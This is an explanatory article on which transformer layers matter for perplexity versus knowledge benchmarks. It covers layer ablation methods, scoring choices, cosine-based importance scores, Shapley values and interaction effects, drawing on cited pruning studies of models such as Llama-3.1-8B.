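# Which layers of a large language model matter for perplexity and which for knowledge tasks

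## Layers, perplexity and knowledge tests

A large language model uses a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, to compute how probable each possible next word in a text is. Researchers remove layers from trained models partly to make the models faster and partly to learn which abilities depend on those layers. Which layers matter depends on the ability being tested. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed eight of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and patched the gap with a simple linear correction. When they chose the eight to protect next-word prediction, the model had a perplexity of 22.6 (lower is better) but scored only 27.0% on the MMLU exam, where guessing earns 25%. When they removed a block of deep layers instead, perplexity was worse, at 39.4, but the exam score was 67.1%.

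Such results could mean that early and late layers serve next-word prediction while middle layers hold knowledge. Judging this interpretation requires knowing what a layer contributes to the computation, what perplexity averages over, and how a knowledge test turns a model's probabilities into a score.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer then adds to the stream.

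A layer (one transformer block) has two sublayers. At each token, the attention sublayer computes a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately, expanding the vector to a much greater width, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking the result back to 4,096 numbers. Before each sublayer, a normalisation step rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size, so the sublayer's output depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. The vector in the stream keeps its original length. Designs vary slightly; Google's Gemma 3, for example, also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.

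If h_l stands for the residual stream after layer l, and f_l for everything that the layer's two sublayers add, then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1)).

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position once more, and a final matrix converts it into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A single pass through the model produces these probabilities at every position in the text, so scoring long passages takes little compute.

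The plus sign in the equation is the reason why anyone can delete a layer and still get output. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, make the point by unrolling the equation over all L layers:

h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L-1)).

The final vector is the embedding plus a sum of contributions, all of the same width. Deleting layer l strikes one term from the sum and passes h_(l-1) straight to the next layer, which now computes

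h_(l+1) = h_(l-1) + f_(l+1)(h_(l-1)).

The model still runs when a layer is removed. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the next layer receives the usual vector minus one contribution. If each layer's output replaced its input instead, removing a layer would give the next one a vector quite unlike any it received in training.

The terms are not independent, as Gromov and colleagues stress, because each layer's input contains the output of all the layers before it. Deleting a layer therefore also changes every later term, which can do more damage than losing one of many independent terms would. Deleting an early layer changes more terms than deleting a late one. The damage stays small only if the missing layer would have changed the stream very little, or if later layers are robust to the change. Researchers find out which layers these are by ablation, which means removing or replacing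 part of the trained model and measuring what gets worse.

### Loss and perplexity

The most common thing to measure is the training objective itself. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all N tokens of a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)].

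The loss is measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of e^2.0, about 7.4, and a loss of 2.5 nats is a perplexity of about 12.2. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256 and a loss of 11.8 nats.

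Equal increases in loss multiply perplexity by equal factors, so adding half a nat multiplies it by 1.65 whatever its starting value. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the intact Llama model had a perplexity of 13.7. Even the removal that better preserved prediction did real damage, raising the loss by 0.50 nats, while the deep-block removal raised it by 1.06 nats.

Perplexity also depends on the text and how it is divided. Researchers mostly use WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, or C4, a large scrape of web pages. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe two problems in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. The first tokens of a passage are also hard to predict because they have little context,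 so short passages give higher perplexities. Su and colleagues scored sequences of only 256 tokens, which probably explains part of the rather high perplexity of 13.7. Nearly all work on layer removal compares a model with a pruned copy of itself on the same passages, so neither problem matters much there.

Perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens, so it can hide large changes on a few of them. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a specific fact, and that an ablation cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 0.5 to 0.01 but doesn't change the others. The loss on the factual tokens rises by 3.9 nats, but the overall loss rises by only 0.04 and perplexity by about 4%. A model could in principle lose most of its factual knowledge with little change in perplexity.

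### What the tests ask

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the exam in the opening comparison. MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history, law, professional medicine and elementary mathematics. Researchers usually put five solved examples from the same subject before each question, which is called the 5-shot setting. ARC is also multiple-choice, with four options for almost all questions, but it covers school science and is split into an Easy and a Challenge set.

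Two other tests need little schooling. In HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description, such as one of a woman chasing a dog she wants to bathe. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled other models, but people still get 95.6% right. WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), consists of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one example, the model must decide whether Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six, had less time to get ready for school. People score 94%. Unlike all of these tests, GSM8K has no answer options. It consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and the model must write out a solution that ends in the right number.

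The table's last column gives scores for the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The GSM8K score comes from *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from Su and colleagues.

| Test | Answer | Guessing | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | one of four options | 25% | 68.4% |
| ARC-Easy | one of four options, with rare exceptions | about 25% | 79.7% |
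| ARC-Challenge | one of four options, with rare exceptions | about 25% | 55.6% |
| HellaSwag | one of four endings | 25% | 71.0% |
| WinoGrande | one of two candidates | 50% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | a number, written out | near 0% | 83.8% |

An ablation can lower a score only by the gap between the last column and the guessing column, and that gap differs a lot between tests. A fall of ten points is nearly half of the gap on WinoGrande and less than a quarter of it on MMLU. When Sreenivas and colleagues removed 16 layers that they had ranked one at a time, the pruned model's WinoGrande accuracy was 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Small differences near that level mean little, because most researchers use the public validation set, which has 1,267 items according to *WinoWhat* (2025). With so few items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone.

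### Knowledge, commonsense and reasoning

These tests measure different things. Knowing which vessel supplies the parathyroid glands is factual knowledge, which a model either learned in training or did not. Seeing that a late riser has less time before school is commonsense, and working through a word problem in several steps is reasoning. Papers on layer removal do not separate these categories consistently. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, classify HellaSwag and a set of mathematical problems as knowledge. Gromov and colleagues classify HellaSwag as reasoning. Sreenivas and colleagues classify HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge as commonsense, while *TELL-TALE* (2025) lists WinoGrande and ARC among its "knowledge-intensive" tasks.

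The inconsistent labelling matters because the labels end up in the conclusions. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B, found that HellaSwag accuracy collapsed only when they removed the earliest ones, and took this as evidence that knowledge sits in shallow layers. Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of deep layers from the larger Llama-2-70B, found that HellaSwag accuracy fell immediately, and took this as evidence that deep layers support reasoning. The two findings may well be compatible, since the models and the kinds of removal differed. But neither finding is about factual knowledge, although a reader who relied on the labels alone would think the first one was.

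Strictly defined, a knowledge task mainly tests recall of facts learned in training. MMLU is the usual choice, but it is imperfect because Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to test problem solving as well as world knowledge. Nine of the ten subjects on which the early model GPT-3 did worst involved a lot of mathematics or calculation.

### Two ways of marking an answer

The same question can also yield different marks depending on how one reads off the answer. Under likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to each of the fixed options and counts the most probable one as its choice. For MMLU the options are usually the letters A, B, C and D, one token each. For ARC and HellaSwag they are often whole phrases, and the log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

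log P(answer | question) = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …

Longer answers have more negative terms in their summed log-probability, so evaluators often divide the sum by length. For example, if a two-token answer has a probability of 0.3 at each token and a five-token answer has 0.5 at each, the short answer has the higher sum (−2.4 versus −3.5), but the long answer has the higher average per token (−0.7 versus −1.2).

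In generation scoring, which GSM8K uses, the model writes its answer token by token, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. The model has to produce usable text, stop at a sensible point and follow the expected format. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, an early mistake can spoil the rest of the solution. Likelihood scoring is far more lenient, since the correct option only has to be more probable than the other options, even if all of them are improbable. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while exact matching of written answers is standard for models trained further as assistants.

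Question format affects results even within likelihood scoring. Biderman and colleagues tested the open model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy and got 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer phrases, but 26.5%, close to guessing, when they listed the options and compared the letters. The model contained the same facts both times. On an MMLU-style exam, a layer that only helped connect an answer with its letter would therefore look like a layer that stores knowledge. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. As the researchers removed layers from the end of the stack, scores on other knowledge tests declined steadily, but the MMLU score stayed level until they removed one particular layer, when it dropped sharply.

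### The claim as two propositions

The idea that early and late layers matter for perplexity while middle layers hold knowledge combines two claims, neither of which implies the other. "Early", "middle" and "late" mean roughly the first, second and last third of the model's layers.

The perplexity proposition is that ablating early or late layers raises a model's loss more than ablating the same number of middle layers. Sreenivas and colleagues reported this pattern when they removed contiguous blocks of layers and measured the loss. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Nemotron-H 8B, a model that mixes attention with another kind of layer, but measures how far the next-token probabilities move from those of the intact model. A model whose loss rose as much after removing middle layers as after removing the same number of early or late layers would be a counterexample.

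The knowledge proposition is that ablating middle layers lowers accuracy on knowledge tasks more than ablating the same number of late layers. It deliberately excludes early layers. In each of four models, Su and colleagues found a few pairs of adjacent layers, usually the first ones, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. A model in that state tends to fail at everything, so a poor exam score is not evidence about knowledge in particular. The proposition is worded in terms of accuracy rather than which layers "hold" knowledge, because an ablation shows that a score depends on a layer but does not by itself show that the layer stores facts.

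This proposition is less secure. Su and colleagues support it for MMLU, but Song and colleagues place knowledge in the shallow layers, and Gromov and colleagues also suspect that shallow layers play the critical part. Gromov and colleagues' results partly fit the proposition, because MMLU scores held up after many deep layers were removed. But they also partly conflict with it, because Llama-2-70B kept most of its score until at least 40% of its layers were removed, and a contiguous block that long extends beyond the last third of the model, so it must have included some middle layers.

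## How the importance of a single layer is measured

The perplexity and knowledge propositions both concern what a model loses when layers are missing. The simplest experiment removes one layer at a time. A researcher chooses a trained model, a dataset and a score, such as the loss on WikiText-2 or accuracy on MMLU, and computes the score for the intact model. They then skip layer 1, so that the embedding passes straight into layer 2, and compute the score again on the same data. After recording the difference they restore layer 1, skip layer 2, and continue to the end of the stack. If L_0 is the intact model's loss and L_(−i) is the loss without layer i, the importance of layer i is

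I_i = L_(−i) − L_0.

For accuracy, higher is better, so the subtraction is reversed: I_i = A_0 − A_(−i). The importance values for all the layers form a layer-importance map. The map below is for an invented six-layer model that, when intact, has a loss of 2.00 nats and scores 65% on an exam where guessing earns 25%.

| Skipped layer | Loss | Rise in loss | Exam score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
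| 1 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 25% | 40 points |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.15 | 61% | 4 points |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 45% | 20 points |
| 4 | 2.04 | 0.04 | 60% | 5 points |
| 5 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 64% | 1 point |
| 6 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 63% | 2 points |

Layer 1 is a critical layer because the model fails at everything without it. Among the other five layers, layer 6 matters most for the loss and layer 3 for the exam, even though both columns come from the same six ablations.

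In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2025) skipped each layer of Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B in turn and measured perplexity on a collection of books and accuracy on MMLU. Skipping most layers from the middle of the stack onwards made little difference, while the first few layers and the last one mattered much more. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones and found that models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Much of the argument about which layers hold knowledge therefore rests on small differences between layers that all look nearly dispensable.

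### Removing half a layer

Each layer adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the MLP, so a researcher can also skip just one of them. Men and colleagues did this for the last layer of Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.60 with the layer intact. Skipping attention raised perplexity to 7.65 (a loss increase of 0.01 nats), skipping the MLP raised it to 12.35 (0.49 nats), and skipping both raised it to 13.37 (0.56 nats). Almost all of the last layer's importance for prediction comes from its MLP.

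In *BlockPruner*, Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly scored every sublayer this way and removed the least important one. Their results show a difference between attention and MLP sublayers that scores for whole layers would miss. In two Llama-2 models, removing only attention sublayers did less harm than removing only MLPs until about 17% of the model was gone, after which performance fell sharply.

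*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers one model whose layers run in sequence and another whose layers contain two components side by side. Skipping a layer in the first model also removes that layer's MLP, whereas disabling one component in the second leaves the other running, so the same drop in performance in both models does not imply equal importance.

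### What to put in the layer's place

Skipping a layer amounts to replacing its output, f_i, with zero. Zero seems neutral, but the later layers never received it in training. Suppose that a layer adds nearly the same vector to the stream whatever the text is. The vector contains no information about the text, yet the later layers have adapted to its presence and may fail without it. Mean ablation avoids this problem by adding the layer's average output over many texts:

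h_i = h_(i-1) + average of f_i.

The model then loses whatever the layer computed about this particular text but keeps the constant part.

Removing the constant part can raise perplexity enormously. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream are at least a thousand times larger than the typical entry, mostly at the first token and at a few uninformative ones. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these entries to zero in Llama-2-7B, and perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.13 to 8,977. Replacing them with their averages, computed separately for first tokens and other tokens, left perplexity at 5.13. Zeroing the entries had much less effect in some other models, raising the perplexity of Falcon-2-11B from 4.91 to 5.28 and leaving that of OPT-6.7B unchanged.

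Owen and colleagues changed individual entries rather than whole layers. But in Llama-2-7B the large entries first appear within a single early layer, so skipping that layer presumably removes them too. The layer could then appear hugely important on a map because it produces a constant that the rest of the model relies on, so its importance would not show that it does any elaborate processing of the text.

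Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation: deletion, the loss of information that the component computed about the input, and spoofing, the harm done by the replacement itself. The replacement may resemble the output for some other input or be unlike anything the later layers received in training. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2-small, an early model, on sentences in which it must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean, so most of the damage from zero ablation on this task was spoofing.

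In some models, the ranking of components also depends on whether their values are replaced with zeros or with a mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on small sets of individual units. The resulting accuracy losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five models, the units' averages are very close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. GPT-2's averages often differ from zero.

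The choice also matters more when researchers remove more of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the choice changed results by seven points when researchers replaced the components they thought a prediction needed, but by thirty points when they replaced everything except those components.

Skipping a layer is the appropriate test for pruning, because the pruned model will have nothing in that layer's place unless a repair adds it. Replacing the layer's output with its mean or the best constant is better suited to finding where a computation happens. Most of the layer-by-layer measurements in the debate over perplexity and knowledge come from skipping, so they include the effects of any spoofing it causes, meaning misleading input to later layers.

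### Measuring change instead of damage

The loss compares a model's predictions with the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares them with the intact model's predictions. If p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability that the ablated model gives to it, then at each position

KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)],

and the researcher averages the result over positions. Suppose that the intact model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and that after an ablation the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.22 nats. If the first token comes next, the loss has actually fallen by 0.47 nats. If the second comes next, the loss has risen by 0.92. The average of those two changes is 0.22, and this holds in general: the KL divergence is the expected rise in loss on text drawn from the intact model's own probabilities.

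KL divergence compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, so it needs no correct answers, and it is never negative. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses it for open-ended prompts. The intact model writes a response, and both models then predict each of its tokens from the same preceding ones, so early differences cannot compound. However, a large divergence shows only that the predictions changed. On a multiple-choice exam, an ablation could shift a lot of probability among wrong answers, or even towards the right one, and still look harmful.

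### Scores that need no ablation

All of these methods require a separate run of the dataset for every layer. Two popular shortcuts need only one run of the intact model, because they measure how much each layer changes the vector that passes through it. Men and colleagues call their version Block Influence:

BI_i = 1 − average of [h_(i-1) · h_i / (|h_(i-1)| |h_i|)].

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the stream before and after layer i, and it is averaged over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer scores 0 if it leaves the stream's direction unchanged and 1 if it turns it by a right angle. Men and colleagues use the angle rather than the distance between the two vectors because the normalisation before each sublayer makes the stream's length largely irrelevant.

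Gromov and colleagues use the angle itself, scaled so that opposite directions have a distance of 1:

d(h_l, h_(l+n)) = (1/π) × arccos [h_l · h_(l+n) / (|h_l| |h_(l+n)|)].

The distance covers a single layer when n = 1 and a contiguous block of layers when n is larger. It is measured only at the last token of each passage, the only position whose vector can depend on the whole passage, and averaged over 10,000 passages. Distances were generally smallest between deep layers, but blocks containing the last layer had some of the largest.

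For any one pair of vectors, Block Influence (BI) and angular distance (d) can each be calculated from the other, since BI = 1 − cos(πd). If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the residual stream and a tenth as long, the stream turns by 5.7 degrees, giving a Block Influence of 0.005 and an angular distance of 0.032. The two measures can rank layers differently only because of which tokens the researchers include and how they average the scores.

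Choosing layers to remove is much faster with the cosine score than with accuracy. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) used several scores to choose a quarter of the layers of Llama-3-8B for removal, recomputing each score after every removal. The cosine score took 8.6 minutes on average, and accuracy took 4.6 hours.

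### How well the angle predicts the damage

Hinostroza and colleagues also tested whether a layer's cosine score predicts how much accuracy falls when that layer is skipped. They skipped each of the 28 middle layers in three 32-layer models and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, because skipping the layers that most change the direction of the residual stream would cause the largest losses. The actual correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The most striking failure was layer 16 of OLMo, which barely changed the stream's direction, yet skipping it cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge to chance.

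They also report that the cosine score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This standard is very strict, since it counts a miss by one place as an error. A random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases. By their looser standard, 53.6% of the ranks were substantially wrong. The correlations would probably also be stronger with the first two and last two layers included, since those layers clearly matter. The cosine score can thus identify the important layers at the ends of a stack, but it is a poor guide to differences among the middle layers, which the knowledge proposition depends on.

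A layer that turns the residual stream only slightly can still matter, because later layers may amplify its contribution. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The layer's Block Influence is only 0.00005. But if an MLP ten layers later responds to that component by adding a vector of length 50 that makes the right answer probable, skipping the first layer removes that vector and the model gets the answer wrong. Another layer could add a component of length 50, also at right angles to the stream, in a direction that nothing later in the model uses. Its Block Influence would be 0.11, about two thousand times higher, but skipping it would barely change the output.

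Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a model can depend entirely on its lowest-scoring layer. For any set of distinct inputs and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly but gets every answer wrong if the layer with that score, the lowest in the model, is removed. The theorem doesn't show how common such layers are, but layer 16 of OLMo suggests that trained models contain milder cases.

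Other ways of comparing representations have the same weakness. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) used one such measure, centred kernel alignment, to choose a layer to delete from Qwen3-8B. It selected layer 7, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by 9.6%. Garcia then swapped pairs of layers and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. This test selected layer 17, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

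The cosine score can still be useful for pruning. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B using a mixture of data from eight tests, the average score on those tests fell from 70.0% to 65.0% when they chose layers by accuracy, to 60.1% by cosine score, and to 47.1% by perplexity. Even a direct ablation score can lead to poor choices of layers if it measures a different objective from the one that matters, as *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* also argues.

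### Averaging over contexts with Shapley values

Single-layer ablation measures a layer's contribution only when every other layer is present. If two layers can do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look dispensable. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by averaging a layer's contribution over many different sets of other layers.

A hypothetical model with three layers scores 40 points above guessing on an exam. It scores 36 points above guessing with layers 1 and 2 or with layers 1 and 3, 8 with layer 1 alone, and 0 without layer 1. Starting with no layers, there are six possible orders for switching them on one at a time, each in its usual place in the stack.

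| Order | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 28 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28 | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values always add up to the full score, here 40. Skipping one layer at a time would instead give importances of 40, 4 and 4, which add up to 48. Layers 2 and 3 rise from 4 to 6 because each is valuable when the other is absent. Layer 1 falls from 40 to 28 because it achieves little on its own. For n layers and a score v, the general formula is

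φ_i = sum over all sets S without layer i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of layers in the set. If layers contributed independently, the second bracket would be the same for every S and the Shapley value would equal the single-layer score, as *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out.

A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible sets of layers, so for language models researchers have to test only a sample of them. *TACTICL* (2026) computes exact values by testing every set, but it does so for a small model that makes predictions from tables of data.

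Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated the importance of each attention and MLP sublayer separately. To reduce the number of combinations of sublayers to test, they removed at most four sublayers at once, because a model missing many of them scores at chance. They also removed only adjacent sublayers, on the grounds that neighbours affect each other most. By their formula, this leaves 248 combinations for the 64 sublayers of Llama-3-8B, instead of about 18 billion billion.

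Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first shortcut overestimates the values, because it leaves out many contexts in which a sublayer adds almost nothing. They maintain that the ranking stays accurate but list possible sampling bias as a limitation. Their estimate departs considerably from the exact formula, which gives equal total weight to every size of S. Contexts in which at most three other sublayers are missing therefore make up only 4/64, or about 6%, of a true Shapley value. Their estimate is closer to an ablation score averaged over a few slightly damaged models. It may well be more useful than the exact value, which would come mostly from models too damaged to answer anything.

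A few early sublayers dominated the results on six tests of science knowledge, commonsense and reading comprehension. The top three accounted for 29% of the total value in Llama-3-8B, 37% in Llama-3-70B and 37.5% in Mixtral-8x7B, a model that replaces each MLP with a set of specialised MLPs. Zhang and colleagues call these sublayers "cornerstone layers". In both Llama models, two of the three are the sublayers of the first layer. The other is the MLP of the second layer in Llama-3-8B and of the fourth layer in Llama-3-70B.

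They then skipped sublayers one at a time as a check:

| Model | Average fall, cornerstone sublayers | Average fall, other sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23.5 points | 1.3 points |

Skipping one cornerstone sublayer usually reduced the Llama models to chance accuracy, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests. Plain ablation therefore finds the same critical parts as the Shapley estimates, with less computation. Averaging over different sets of remaining layers could reveal more about the rest of the stack, where layers may compensate for each other's removal, but four adjacent removals are a limited test of that.

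In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) later widened the contexts in which each layer is tested. They treat whole layers as the units and test every combination within a sliding window of neighbours, including combinations with gaps. With a window of five layers, a 32-layer model requires 512 combinations. They also measure the model's value by the reciprocal of perplexity instead of accuracy, which limits the influence of critical layers. For example, if perplexity jumps from 5 to 10,000, the value falls by almost 0.2, the most it can fall from that starting point.

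Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, drop the restriction to neighbouring layers. They remove random sets of layers from anywhere in the stack and measure the perplexity of each pruned model, with a fixed share of the samples for each number of layers kept. They then train a small neural network to predict the results for untested sets, and calculate approximate Shapley values from its predictions. This method can capture interactions between distant layers, but the accuracy of the values depends on the network's predictions. Ding and colleagues also found that removing other layers changed the importance rankings of middle layers much more than those of early and late ones. In *All for 1-Bit*, researchers shrink layers instead of removing them.

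### Sampling noise and scores at the floor

Most layers make little difference individually, so chance can easily reorder them. The uncertainty in an accuracy change depends on how many answers change. Suppose that skipping a layer turns 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right on a test with 1,267 questions. The score falls by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. A fall of two standard errors is weaker evidence in a map of 32 layers than in a test of one layer, because one or two of the 32 would show a change that large in either direction by chance even if none of them mattered. The average falls of 0.4 to 2.8 points that Zhang and colleagues report for non-cornerstone sublayers on individual tests are of similar size. Averages over many sublayers are fairly reliable, but a ranking of those sublayers by accuracy would not be.

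Loss is less noisy than task accuracy for the same amount of text, because every token contributes to it and it reflects small changes in probability. Garcia ranked layer pairs in GPT-2-Medium by KL divergence, first with 20 prompts and then with 100, and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two. Zhong and colleagues saw no significant improvement in pruning beyond 256 text samples. Ding and colleagues used only ten calibration samples. Their perplexity was 14.98 without layer 27, 14.99 without layer 10 and 15.02 without layer 11, a spread of 0.002 nats, so the order of these three layers could easily change with ten different passages.

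Large effects have a different problem, because accuracy cannot fall much below the guessing rate. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore express importance as the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

relevance = 1 − max(A_(−i) − r, 0) / (A_0 − r),

where r is the accuracy of guessing and A_0 must be above it. The correction makes tests with different guessing rates comparable, but it cannot recover information that the floor has removed. Two layers that each reduce a model to guessing both have a relevance of 1, even if perplexity is 50 without one and 10,000 without the other. The formula is also unstable for weak models: if the intact model scores 27% on a four-option exam, losing a single point gives a relevance of 0.5.

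The floor at chance accuracy also affects comparisons between models. Removing a cornerstone sublayer lowered accuracy by 36.7 points in Llama-3-70B and only 29.3 in Llama-3-8B, but both models usually dropped to chance, so the difference may only reflect the larger model's higher starting accuracy.

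## What changes when several layers are removed together

Pruning usually removes several layers at once. If layers contributed independently, the total damage would be the sum of their single-layer scores. In practice it usually is not. Suppose that skipping layer 10 raises the loss by 0.10 nats, skipping layer 11 raises it by 0.12, and skipping both raises it by 0.35. The sum of the two scores is only 0.22, so the interaction between the layers is

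0.35 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.13 nats.

A positive interaction means that removing both layers raises the loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases, which can happen if each layer partly compensates for the absence of the other. The interaction is negative when removing either layer alone already makes the model fail, because removing the second then does little further damage. If removing each layer alone raises the loss by 5 nats and removing both raises it by 6, the interaction is 6 − (5 + 5) = −4 nats.

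The best pair of layers to remove may not be the two with the lowest individual scores. In an example from Ding and colleagues, layers 27 and 10 did the least damage individually, but removing 10 and 11 gave a slightly lower perplexity than removing 27 and 10 (15.43 against 15.45). That gap is only 0.002 nats, so it is weak evidence. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, report a much larger effect in Llama-3-8B, which had a perplexity of 5.5 on WikiText-2 when intact. Removing one set of layers raised perplexity to 188, but removing further layers along with that set brought it down to 24, a fall in loss of 2 nats. Adding up positive layer scores could not predict this fall, because each extra layer removed would increase the total.

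### Splitting the damage into interactions

The Möbius transform extends the subtraction above to any number of layers. If c(S) is the rise in loss when a set S of layers is missing, the interaction term for that set is

μ(S) = sum over all subsets R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × c(R),

where |S| is the number of layers in the set. Adding the terms for all the subsets gives back the total damage:

c(S) = sum over all subsets R of S of μ(R).

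For a single layer, μ is the ordinary ablation score. For three layers, the formula takes the damage from removing all three, subtracts the damage from each pair and adds back the damage from each single layer. The table extends the invented example to a third layer.

| Missing layers | Rise in loss, c | Interaction term, μ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
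| 10 and 11 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 12 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The last column adds up to 0.70. Less than half of that comes from the single-layer scores.

On a single-layer map, layer 12 would look the least important of the three, with a score of 0.08. Once layers 10 and 11 are gone, removing it raises the loss by another 0.35 nats (0.70 − 0.35), more than four times as much. The extra 0.27 is the sum of the three interaction terms that include layer 12. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that, for changes in a model's logits, removing other components changes a component's effect by the sum of all the interactions it shares with them.

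Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the layers involved. Layer 12 gets 0.08 + 0.04/2 + 0.05/2 + 0.18/3 = 0.185. The Möbius terms show which other layers it interacts with, but this total does not. *Learning to Understand* (2024) illustrates the advantage with words instead of layers. In a model that judges the tone of a sentence, "never" and "fails" have a joint effect that separate scores for the two words would not show.

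The drawback is the number of terms, since every possible set of layers would need its own test.

### Testing every set of layer pairs

To make an exact calculation feasible, Su and colleagues grouped adjacent layers in pairs and removed at most six pairs, or four in the largest model. They tested every set within those limits in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They also tested every set of up to three single layers in Qwen3-1.7B and saw the same pattern of interactions. In total, they scored about 53,000 pruned models, each with and without a repair. They describe the models as four families, although two are Qwen3 models of different sizes.

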